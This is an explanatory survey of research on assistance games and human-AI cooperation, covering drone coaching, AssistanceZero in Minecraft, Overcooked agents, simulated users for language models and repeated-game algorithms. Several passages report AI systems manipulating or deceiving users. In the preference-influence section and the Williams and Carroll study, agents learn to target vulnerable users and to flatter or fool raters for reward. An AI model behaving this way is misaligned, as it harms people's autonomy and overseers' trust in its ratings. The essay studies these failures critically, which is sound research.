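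Wang and colleagues consider this conflict essential to coaching, but it depends on their assumption that the learner cares only about how well she does with help. Someone who takes lessons so that she can fly a drone alone shares the coach's aim, and an assistance game could describe her if its reward included her later solo flights.

Their coach teaches drone racing in a simulator by blending the learner's commands with those of an expert program:

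command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

If the learner's input is a turn of 30 degrees per second and the expert's would be 10, a λ of 0.25 makes the drone turn at 25. The coach chooses λ separately for each control and changes it during the flight. It doesn't observe the learner's skill directly, so it keeps an estimate for each gate, based on how fast she gets through.

Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners whose skill could change. The learners follow the exponential choice model, with a β that rises with skill. Successes help beginners most, while more skilled learners get more out of their failures. Since the value of independence is hard to estimate, they rewarded the coach for increases in skill instead. To justify this substitute, they assume that more skill never makes solo performance worse. They then prove that a coach that makes improvement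 at least as likely as another coach does, at every skill level, also does at least as well on independence.

Their study had 33 participants, 11 for each of three AI coaches. Everyone flew two laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes, and flew two more laps alone. One comparison coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The other was a copilot that intervened only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and complete the course.

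| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Help fades on a schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal intervention | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The new coach's group clearly improved, but the study doesn't establish that this coach was better than the others. Direct comparisons between the groups all favored the new coach, but none was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.09 and 0.16. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small groups and count the result as support for their hypothesis. No group practiced without a coach, so the study also can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of 40 minutes of practice. The final test came at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure how much of the skill people kept.

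### When her preferences shift

A human who chooses differently today than she did last week may have changed her mind, or she may just be tired. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated comparisons changed about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They changed more often when the choice was difficult.

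Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied with no obvious pattern. An agent should follow a considered change and ignore the effects of fatigue, but Keswani and colleagues found that it is hard to tell from choices alone why someone changed. An agent that can't distinguish the two may keep serving old preferences or keep revising its estimate in response to noise.

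The problem is harder when the agent causes the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward MDP, in which the agent's action can affect θ as well as the state of the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

If preferences change in response to play, two learners who are trying to coordinate can fail to do so. In this model, the agent may also benefit from causing those changes.

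For example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before he has seen any, he values being shown them at −100 points. Afterwards he is a conspiracy theorist and values the same thing at +100. If the agent stops, he goes back to his original preferences. Say that doing nothing is worth 0. Over three rounds, the result depends on which preferences the designer uses to score the agent's actions:

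| Preferences that count | Show conspiracies in every round | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −300 | 0 |
| His current preferences in each round | +100 | 0 |
| His final preferences | +300 | 0 |

An agent that judges each round by Bob's **current preferences** can accept a loss in round one to make Bob easier to please later. This standard seems a natural choice because the person who lives through a moment should judge it, but Carroll and colleagues compare it to training recommender systems to maximize clicks over time.

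**Final preferences** benefit from hindsight, which often helps people judge more wisely. But this standard gives no weight to Bob's original objection, so the agent would turn him into a conspiracy theorist even in a one-round game. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then gain by flattering them or hiding information.

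**Initial preferences** give the right answer for Bob, but only because he starts out with no interest in conspiracies. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent will keep him one, and pull him back if he changes his mind. An agent that follows this standard can still change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write, and keeps him writing after he has come to dislike it.

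We can't tell from the numbers which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems desirable. If the −100 stood for a painful first session of therapy, many people would want the agent to go ahead. A designer has to decide which changes are legitimate before the agent can calculate which action is best.

### Longer games and more cautious standards

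In earlier examples, a longer relationship gave the agent more reason to ask questions and wait for approval. When the agent can influence the human's preferences, a longer relationship also gives it more reason to change them. Suppose changing her preferences loses 50 points once and then gains half a point per round. An agent that scores each round by the preferences she has in that round will change them if it plans for more than 100 rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version: if a permanent change between two sets of preferences leads to a higher average reward than the agent could reach without it, influencing her is optimal in any sufficiently long game.

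Planning for only one round removes this incentive but creates others. A recommender system that plans this way will choose clickbait, which people enjoy at first, because the system doesn't count the trust they lose later.

Designers could instead use the preferences the person would have had without the agent, but Derek would still have wanted to be a poet. They could require the agent not to change how the person's preferences develop, but this also rules out helpful influence and often leaves the agent with nothing to do. Or they could pick the preferences they believe are correct, but then they need a way to identify which ones are.

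Carroll and colleagues also propose a standard called ParetoUD. An agent's policy is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Among the acceptable policies, the agent picks one that can't be made better by some of these preferences without becoming worse by others. This would allow a lesson that the person prefers to no lesson both before and after taking it. But in Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings.

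Experiments suggest that the incentive to influence people affects what models learn. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others, so an average over all users could hide the manipulation. These experiments measured how models won good ratings, which a model can do without lastingly changing what a person wants.

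Later writers have considered what the AI should aim for. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern from individuals to societies, whose values also change while a system trained on earlier data stays in use. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence people, that this is not always bad, and that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that the agent maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person.

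One of Kanwal and Tran's limits concerns conflict between the human's short-term wants and her longer-term goals and values. Another requires that she not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist could satisfy the second limit, since he approves of what the agent did to him. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and require that beliefs stay grounded in evidence, and those requirements would have to rule out his case. Someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much, and the agent would have to estimate from the human's behavior how close it was to the limit. Kanwal and Tran offer their mathematics as a starting point and leave these choices open.

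## Does the model work in large tasks with real people?

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as the six recipes or two block shapes in games described above. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent to help a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the agent doesn't.

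### A house the agent can't see

The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. In each round, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The preference parameter θ is the finished house. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns both players one point, and doing either incorrectly loses them one point. The agent learns about the house by watching what the human builds.

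The agent needs little information to give some kinds of help. Once the human has outlined the foundation, for example, the agent can dig it out without knowing what the roof looks like. It needs much more specific knowledge to help with the final decorations.

A belief that gave a probability to every possible house would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Laidlaw and colleagues instead had the agent estimate the probability of each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers. These numbers don't record which blocks tend to go together, but they are enough to score the next move, because the points add up block by block.

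### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy toward those that lead to more reward. Laidlaw and colleagues first used a popular reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent easily learned to build houses it could see. When the house was hidden and the agent had to help a simulated human, the agent trained with standard PPO contributed nothing.

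An untrained agent places most blocks wrongly. If one guess in ten is right, each block earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, while doing nothing earns zero. The agent soon learns to stop building, and then it has little chance to discover when building would earn points. The reward is also very noisy, because it includes points from the human's moves, which the agent controls only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. The agent has to use this one signal to learn both what the human is building and how to help.

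Two changes helped slightly. One rewarded the agent only for its own moves, and the other added a training signal for placing correct blocks. With both, the agent built 7.2 percent of the house. But the first change means the players no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an agent could gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the house and planning the next block

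The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating many possible continuations before each move. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, requires the program to compute what each move leads to and how good the result is. An agent in an assistance game can't compute either, because the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on θ.

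AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the block type at each location from the history of play. The network also suggests promising actions for the agent and estimates how much reward is still to come. The search uses these outputs as follows:

1. It picks an agent action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
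3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the points earned, using the agent's belief about the house.
4. It continues from there until it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, and uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward.
5. It adds the result to the running average for each action along the way.

After many repetitions, the agent favors the action that the search chose most often.

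The simulated human actions also change the agent's belief. If the search simulates her placing a window, the network updates its prediction of the house to include the window. This search can therefore allow for gradual learning, unlike Fern and colleagues' shortcut, which assumed that all uncertainty would be gone after one step.

The network also gets a clearer training signal than PPO does. The training program has access to the true house and the simulated human's actions, so it can correct each prediction directly.

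Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods on houses that the agents had not seen during training:

| Agent | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of house built by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took 21 percent fewer actions and the pair completed more of the house. The agent did just as well when it chose actions directly from the network's output, without searching, so the search was useful mainly during training. In a separate test, a version without memory did not help, as expected if the agent has to infer the house from a sequence of human actions.

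### What Overcooked showed about human models

An agent that works well with a simulated human may still work badly with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in a simplified version of Overcooked. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

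Some of their agents learned by self-play, which means practicing with copies of themselves. Self-play works well for competitive games like Go, where an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. But when the players share a reward, a partner's mistake hurts both. In one small example, the agent chooses a move because the best reply would earn 8 points, but the human chooses the other reply and they earn 1.

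To train a different kind of agent, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 two-person games in each of five kitchen layouts. They used the recordings to build a human model through behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action from the current state. They then trained an agent to earn as much as possible when playing with this model.

Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the self-play agents in three layouts and about as much as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated humans couldn't do. In one layout, for example, a self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its soup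 while the human filled the bottom one. In another, a self-play agent kept colliding with people until they gave way.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even agents trained with a human model got stuck in the simplest layout when people varied their play, for instance by leaving plates on several counters. Other researchers have tried training agents with more varied partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played one layout with an agent that had practiced with partners following different conventions. On average, they scored higher with it than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

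Agents may also need to train in a variety of kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many layouts so that it would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied layouts with varied partners and includes a study with 73 people. In its simulations, methods that trained agents on a single layout failed on 100 new ones.

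### A human model for Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint acted as an assistant. They used the recordings to build and test eight human models, including these four:

| Human model | Prediction error when building alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
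|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behavior cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models learned only by seeking reward. Both built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The PPO model approximates the exponential choice model. Behavior cloning predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly. The fourth model used tree search to choose rewarding actions while staying close to what the cloned model would do. It predicted people's actions almost as well as behavior cloning and built at nearly human speed.

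Agents trained with the two reward-seeking human models did worst when paired with other simulated humans, while those trained with the model that combines cloning and planning did best overall. The earlier comparison with PPO used a cloned human. Under the combined model, the simulated human working alone completed 90.0 percent of the house in 245 actions. AssistanceZero raised completion to 92.6 percent and reduced the human's actions to 179.

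The training method holds the human model fixed and searches for the assistant's best response to it, much like the approach of Fern and colleagues. It therefore finds only the assistant's half of a joint policy. The simulated human may still reproduce some teaching if people taught the assistant in the recorded sessions.

### Sixteen people build houses

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the agent with 16 people. Each person received a different house and built it once for practice, then four more times in a varied order: alone, with the AssistanceZero agent, with a fine-tuned agent and with an expert human assistant. The researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had.

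The fine-tuned agent's training was meant to resemble the way language models are usually trained. The agent first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprints, then learned from the recorded sessions to imitate the experienced assistant. In simulation, it built only 2.9 percent of the house.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
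|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They were impressed by how the agent learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, the agent broke others that were wrong for the same reason. In one example, the agent built the walls too high, then lowered the rest after the person removed a single block.

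This is the strongest evidence so far that the approach can scale, because the agent helped unfamiliar people build unfamiliar houses. But the sample was small, and the task fit the theory unusually well. Each person had an exact, unchanging goal they could look at while playing, which is rare in real requests.

The comparison with the fine-tuned agent was also limited because that agent had only nine sessions of expert assistance to imitate, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings. They did not test an agent trained on human ratings, so the study can't show that assistance games produce better agents than human ratings do. Standard rating methods compare single responses, and a rater would struggle to judge whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up.

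Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announces an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows the same set-up. The company calls it an early demo and plans to apply the method to other areas.

### A good score without teamwork

The Minecraft results show that the agent is useful, but not how the players work together. In their Overcooked study, Biswas and colleagues counted constructive interdependencies, in which one player's action sets up a later action by the other and helps complete the task. For example, one player puts an onion on a counter and the other cooks it in a soup that they deliver. Passing the onion back and forth doesn't count, because it doesn't help complete the task.

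Thirty-one people played Overcooked with four kinds of agents in two layouts. In one layout, neither player can make soup alone, so they have to pass things to each other. Teams with more constructive interdependencies tended to score higher in this layout, with a correlation of 0.81. In the other, either player can make soup alone, and the correlation was only 0.19. Score differences therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variation in interdependence in the first layout, but less than 4 percent in the second.

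A score can be a misleading measure of cooperation. In the layout where cooperation was optional, two types of agent each earned 120 points when playing with copies of themselves, but one type averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other averaged 1.8.

The agents also missed many chances to cooperate with people. When cooperation was optional, they failed to follow up on 70 to 98 percent of the human actions that could have started an exchange, compared with 37 to 41 percent when cooperation was necessary. These figures may overstate how often agents ignored an invitation, because putting an onion on a counter counts as a possible start even if the person just wanted free hands. Passing more items also isn't always better, since two cooks who stay out of each other's way may be coordinating well.

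A score is thus good evidence of cooperation only when a team can't do well without cooperating. In Overcooked, both players know the recipe, so an agent can ignore its partner and still make soup. The Minecraft game partly meets the condition, because the agent can't see the blueprint and has to learn most of the house's details from what the human does. But the number of correct blocks doesn't show whether the players divided the work well.

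Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for constructive interdependencies during training. The agents produced more of them without losing much task reward, but the results are preliminary and come from simulation.

### Training language models as assistance-game agents

Laidlaw and colleagues see two problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training language models on people's ratings. First, it gives models an incentive to mislead raters. Second, it trains models on single answers, so they have little incentive to ask questions when it is unclear what the user wants.

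They propose an assistance game in which the players' actions are chat messages and the preference parameter θ is a written description of a task. One language model, prompted to act as a user with that task, would talk to the model in training. The model in training wouldn't see the description, so it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. Another language model would see the description and judge at the end whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace this judge. The model in training would also have less reason to mislead the user, since the judge decides the reward.

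Researchers have since tested most of this design, though not as a direct replacement for RLHF. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) cite AssistanceZero in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, but present their work as a study of simulated users. Their simulated user has an intent that is hidden from the agent. After up to five exchanges, two language models are given the intent and score the conversation, and the agent learns from the score.

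They compared agents that differed only in the simulated user they had trained with. One kind of simulated user was an ordinary language model prompted to play the part. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. In the main test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw answers from two agents and chose the one they preferred:

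| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first agent |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user vs. starting model | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs. starting model | 58.1% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs. trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% |

The first difference was not statistically significant, but the other two were. In simulation, training with the role-playing user had raised the agent's score with that same user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The improvement didn't carry over to people, much as the self-play agents in Overcooked did well mainly with copies of themselves.

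A larger model produced a significantly better agent when it was fine-tuned, but not when it was prompted to role-play. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed prompting a language model to act as the human, "possibly" with fine-tuning on real conversations. These results suggest that the fine-tuning is essential.

The gains with people were moderate, and the agents were small three-billion-parameter models. On a separate benchmark, training with the fine-tuned user helped most with open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and had no significant advantage over training with the role-playing user in mathematics or coding. The study with people measured which answers they preferred, so it doesn't show whether the agents became more honest or better at asking questions. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' clarification method, which also treats conversation as an assistance game, the agent plans its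 questions during the conversation instead of being trained this way.

Another question is who should provide the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), agents trained on rewards from the simulated user did better on a benchmark than agents trained on scores from a separate judge, and took less computation to train. But rewarding agents this way could bring back the incentive the proposal was meant to remove, because an agent may again earn a high reward by fooling the simulated user.

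An assistant can also be trained without having it infer a goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, so that they would leave important decisions to her. The training used existing text and needed no human ratings. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31 percent higher rate.

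## What if the human and the agent want different things?

The human and the agent may not share a reward when the agent works for someone else. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) notes that language models already serve as negotiators and customer service representatives, and a company might well reward its refund chatbot for paying out as little as possible. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) adds the examples of trading programs and self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers. Training can also give an agent an aim that nobody intended, as happened with the boat-racing system.

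The two players' interests rarely conflict completely. A customer and a refund chatbot may both prefer a quick settlement to a long dispute but disagree about the amount. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players' rewards partly agree and partly conflict. The chatbot can't resolve the conflict by learning more about the customer's preferences, since it may know exactly what she wants and still have a reason to withhold it. But if the two will deal with each other again, each has something to lose by treating the other badly.

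### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the human runs a café and buys vegetables every week from an agent that acts for a wholesaler. She can pay in full or underpay, and the agent can send fresh vegetables or old ones. Each has to choose before seeing what the other has done. In this table, the first number is her reward and the second is the agent's:

| | Agent sends fresh vegetables | Agent sends old vegetables |
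|---|---|---|
| She pays in full | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She underpays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Paying in full and sending fresh vegetables count as cooperating, and the other two actions count as defecting. If the players trade only once, each earns more by defecting whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. They end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

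Repetition makes it possible to punish defection. A player who follows the policy called Grim cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. Suppose both players follow Grim, with a discount factor of γ. If they keep cooperating, each earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now earns 5 points this round and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good when

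3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 1/2.

With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14, so the threat of permanent defection is strong enough to sustain cooperation. With γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 points and defecting 5.4, so the threat is too weak. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by unilaterally returning to cooperation.

The players also must not know which round is the last. If they knew they would trade exactly ten times, they would have no reason to cooperate in round ten, because no one could punish them in a later round. Nothing they did in round nine could then affect round ten, so they would defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round.

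Grim is a harsh policy if players sometimes defect by mistake. Two other policies appear often in this research. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Win-stay-lose-shift, which appeared earlier as a way of choosing between soups, here means cooperating in the first round and afterwards only if both players did the same thing in the round before. Suppose two players follow the same policy and one of them defects once by mistake:

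| Policy of both players | What follows the mistake | Average reward per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | Both defect forever | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | 2.5 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Both defect once, then both cooperate | 3 in the long run |

### Why the folk theorem predicts too little

According to the usual form of the folk theorem, if the players in a repeated game are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any pair of average rewards that the game allows, as long as each gets more than the other could hold them down to. In the café game, each player can hold the other down to 1 point per round.

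The equilibria of the repeated game include very unequal deals. Suppose the agent sends old vegetables every other round and the café owner pays in full anyway, and both cooperate in the remaining rounds. She averages 1.5 points per round and the agent averages 4. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. This is an equilibrium when γ is above about 0.85, because a patient owner would rather average 1.5 points than get the 1 point per round that mutual defection gives her. Repetition gives her some protection, but it doesn't guarantee her a fair share.

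Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium they will reach. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder conclude that equilibrium theory alone is not useful for predicting how often people cooperate. They also reject the common assumption that people cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it, because that assumption fits laboratory behavior very poorly.

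One problem is that the threshold of 1/2 ignores the risk of cooperating with someone who defects. The 0 points that a lone cooperator earns appear nowhere in the calculation, because each player is certain that the other will follow Grim. Suppose instead that the other player is equally likely to follow Grim or to defect in every round. Following Grim is then at least as good as always defecting when

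3 + γ ≥ 6 − 4γ, which means γ ≥ 0.6.

(Both sides are again multiplied by 1 − γ, and by 2 to clear the halves.) This second threshold predicts what people do better than the first. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected data from 161 laboratory sessions, in which 2,612 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. People cooperated 10.5 percent of the time in games where no equilibrium supports cooperation, 18.6 percent in games that pass only the first threshold, and 53.6 percent in games that pass both.

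Even with the second threshold, whether people cooperate depends a lot on chance. In the learning model that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted to the data, people repeat whichever opening move has earned them more in earlier matches, where a match is one repeated game with one partner. Someone whose first few partners defect may therefore learn to defect too. In games of intermediate difficulty, cooperation rates still varied widely between simulated groups after 10,000 matches, with 90 percent of groups falling between 0 and 79 percent.

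People also depart from the theory when they know their partner's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer program that they knew followed Grim. This leaves a simple problem for one player. In the café game, she should always cooperate if γ is above 1/2 and always defect if it is below. Only 1 to 3 percent of participants made the rational choice every time across all their matches, and only 3 to 8 percent did so at least 95 percent of the time. So uncertainty about the other player can't be the whole reason the theory predicts badly.

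Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) ran online experiments in which people played against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximized profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices somewhat better when they faced the algorithm that maximized profit.

How people value points may also matter. Waldner and colleagues simulate human players with prospect theory, a model from psychology in which people judge outcomes against a reference point, and a loss typically weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Suppose the café owner has come to see 3 points per round as normal. Defecting brings her one gain of 2 points, then a loss of 2 points in every later round. Because losses weigh more, the first threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. If she sees 1 point as normal, earning 0 as the only cooperator feels like a loss, and the second threshold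 rises from 0.6 to about 0.67. On this account, cooperation would be harder to start but easier to keep going than the standard theory implies. Waldner and colleagues present their model as an early framework, not a prediction of how people will behave.

### An algorithm with a repertoire

An agent that deals with many people will face conflicts other than the prisoner's dilemma. In the game of Chicken, for example, each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of games with two players and two actions. Tit-for-tat with occasional forgiveness and win-stay-lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games. Only one algorithm, S++, was among the best on all six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

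S++ chooses among ready-made policies, called experts. The version that played with people had 13 of them. Five propose a way to share the rewards and punish a partner who departs from it, and five others do the same without the punishment. The rest include a policy that limits the worst possible result and a simple learner that adapts to the partner. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It computes the experts from the table of rewards before play begins.
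2. It estimates the most that each expert could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its current aspiration, the average reward it considers achievable.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts by a rule that settles for a good enough result, and follows that expert for m rounds.
4. It updates its aspiration and returns to step 2.

The update is

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average reward in the last m rounds

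where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Say the aspiration is 3 points, λ is 0.9, and the algorithm has just earned an average of 1 point over five rounds. Its aspiration falls to 0.59 × 3 + 0.41 × 1 = 2.18. An expert that could earn at most 2.5 points was out of the running before and is now back in.

S++ pursues its own reward and treats its partner fairly only when doing so increases that reward. When two copies played Chicken, each first tried to bully the other, then switched to fair policies when that failed. Against a partner that always bullied, S++ learned to give in. Against a learning algorithm that could be taught to accept less, it kept the larger share. It might also keep the larger share when playing with a person who never resisted.

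In the first trial with people, participants played four different games of at least 50 rounds each. A person and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, and pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

Crandall and colleagues then added messaging to the algorithm and called the new version S#. At the start of each round, both players can send messages from a fixed list. The messages don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding, so economists call them cheap talk. Each expert has its own messages, so what S# announces normally matches what it is about to do. If its partner proposes a plan, S# prefers experts whose plans match the proposal, as long as they meet its aspiration.

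In the final trial, 66 people played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a third game with one another and with S#. Without messages, neither human pairs nor human-S# pairs cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled for both. Participants rated the messages from S# about as useful as those from people, although S# sent more threats and expressions of hatred and less praise.

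Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Once they started cooperating, they rarely stopped, and they usually did what they said they would. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which nearly always lowered their own reward. A sizable number also broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if the people had been as loyal and honest.

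These trials took place before language models could hold a conversation. The screen hid who the partner was, and people often could not tell S# from a person, so the trials don't show whether people would cooperate with a partner they know is a machine. They also don't show whether S# could cooperate without knowing its partner's rewards, because it needed the full table of rewards for both players before play began.

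### Strangers with private rewards

Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, study an agent that joins a group of people whose rewards it doesn't know. Their example is an AI system that assists surgeons. One round is a whole operation, and each member of a pair chooses how to work. These are the rewards when the first surgeon is experienced and the second is not:

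| Experienced surgeon | Partner works fast | Partner takes a balanced approach | Partner works cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works fast | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Takes a balanced approach | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| Works cautiously | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

Both surgeons do best if the experienced one slows down. But experience is private information, so the experienced surgeon may mistake her partner for another expert, work fast, and lower the reward for both.

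The agent in this model is trying to help. Its success depends on how much its partner earns, compared with what she would earn in a good equilibrium of the one-round game. A good equilibrium here means one that no other equilibrium improves on for either player without making the other worse off. If several qualify, the comparison uses the one that is worst for her. The people, however, look after their own rewards. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues make two assumptions about them:

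- **Consistency.** Whoever her partner is, a person earns nearly as much as she would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round, given what her partner actually did.
- **Compatibility.** Two members of the group who work together earn about as much as they would in a good equilibrium of the one-round game.

Consistency and equilibrium are both poor standards for the prisoner's dilemma. If the café owner and the agent always cooperate, she earns 3 points per round, but she could have earned 5 by underpaying for the same deliveries. She therefore fails the consistency test, which holds the deliveries fixed and ignores that the agent would retaliate. The only equilibrium of the one-round game is mutual defection, so by the equilibrium standard a pair that earns 1 point each has succeeded. The theory is about how people with different needs find a good way to work together,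 and doesn't explain how they resist the temptation to cheat.

**Why rationality is not enough.** If people are consistent but not compatible, the agent may be unable to help them even after watching them forever. Suppose the agent can make a person soup or salad. The dish she likes is worth 4 points to her and the other is worth 2, while her own actions affect only the agent's reward. Anything she does is then consistent, so she has no reason to act in a way that reveals her taste. If the two tastes are equally common, the agent can only guess and will be wrong half the time. Compared with always getting the dish she likes, she will lose an average of 1 point per round for as long as they work together.

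Compatible people can have ways of telling each other what they need. Two surgeons who have just met might both start cautiously, and one might then speed up over the next few operations to show that she is experienced. Such conventions are largely arbitrary, so an outsider can't work them out by reasoning and has to learn them from examples, which can take a huge amount of data. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues imagine a group that begins each relationship with a kind of password. The first few actions form a challenge, and a partner who gives the wrong reply gets no further cooperation. If each action has ten possible values, a challenge of six actions can take a million forms, and each extra action multiplies that number by ten. An agent that has never seen a particular form has to guess the reply. The researchers prove that a lower bound of this kind on the data needed holds even when the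 people are both consistent and compatible.

The agent can still learn from much less data if it imitates a group member only until it finds an arrangement that suits its partner. It then sticks to its own side of that arrangement, and a consistent partner will adapt.

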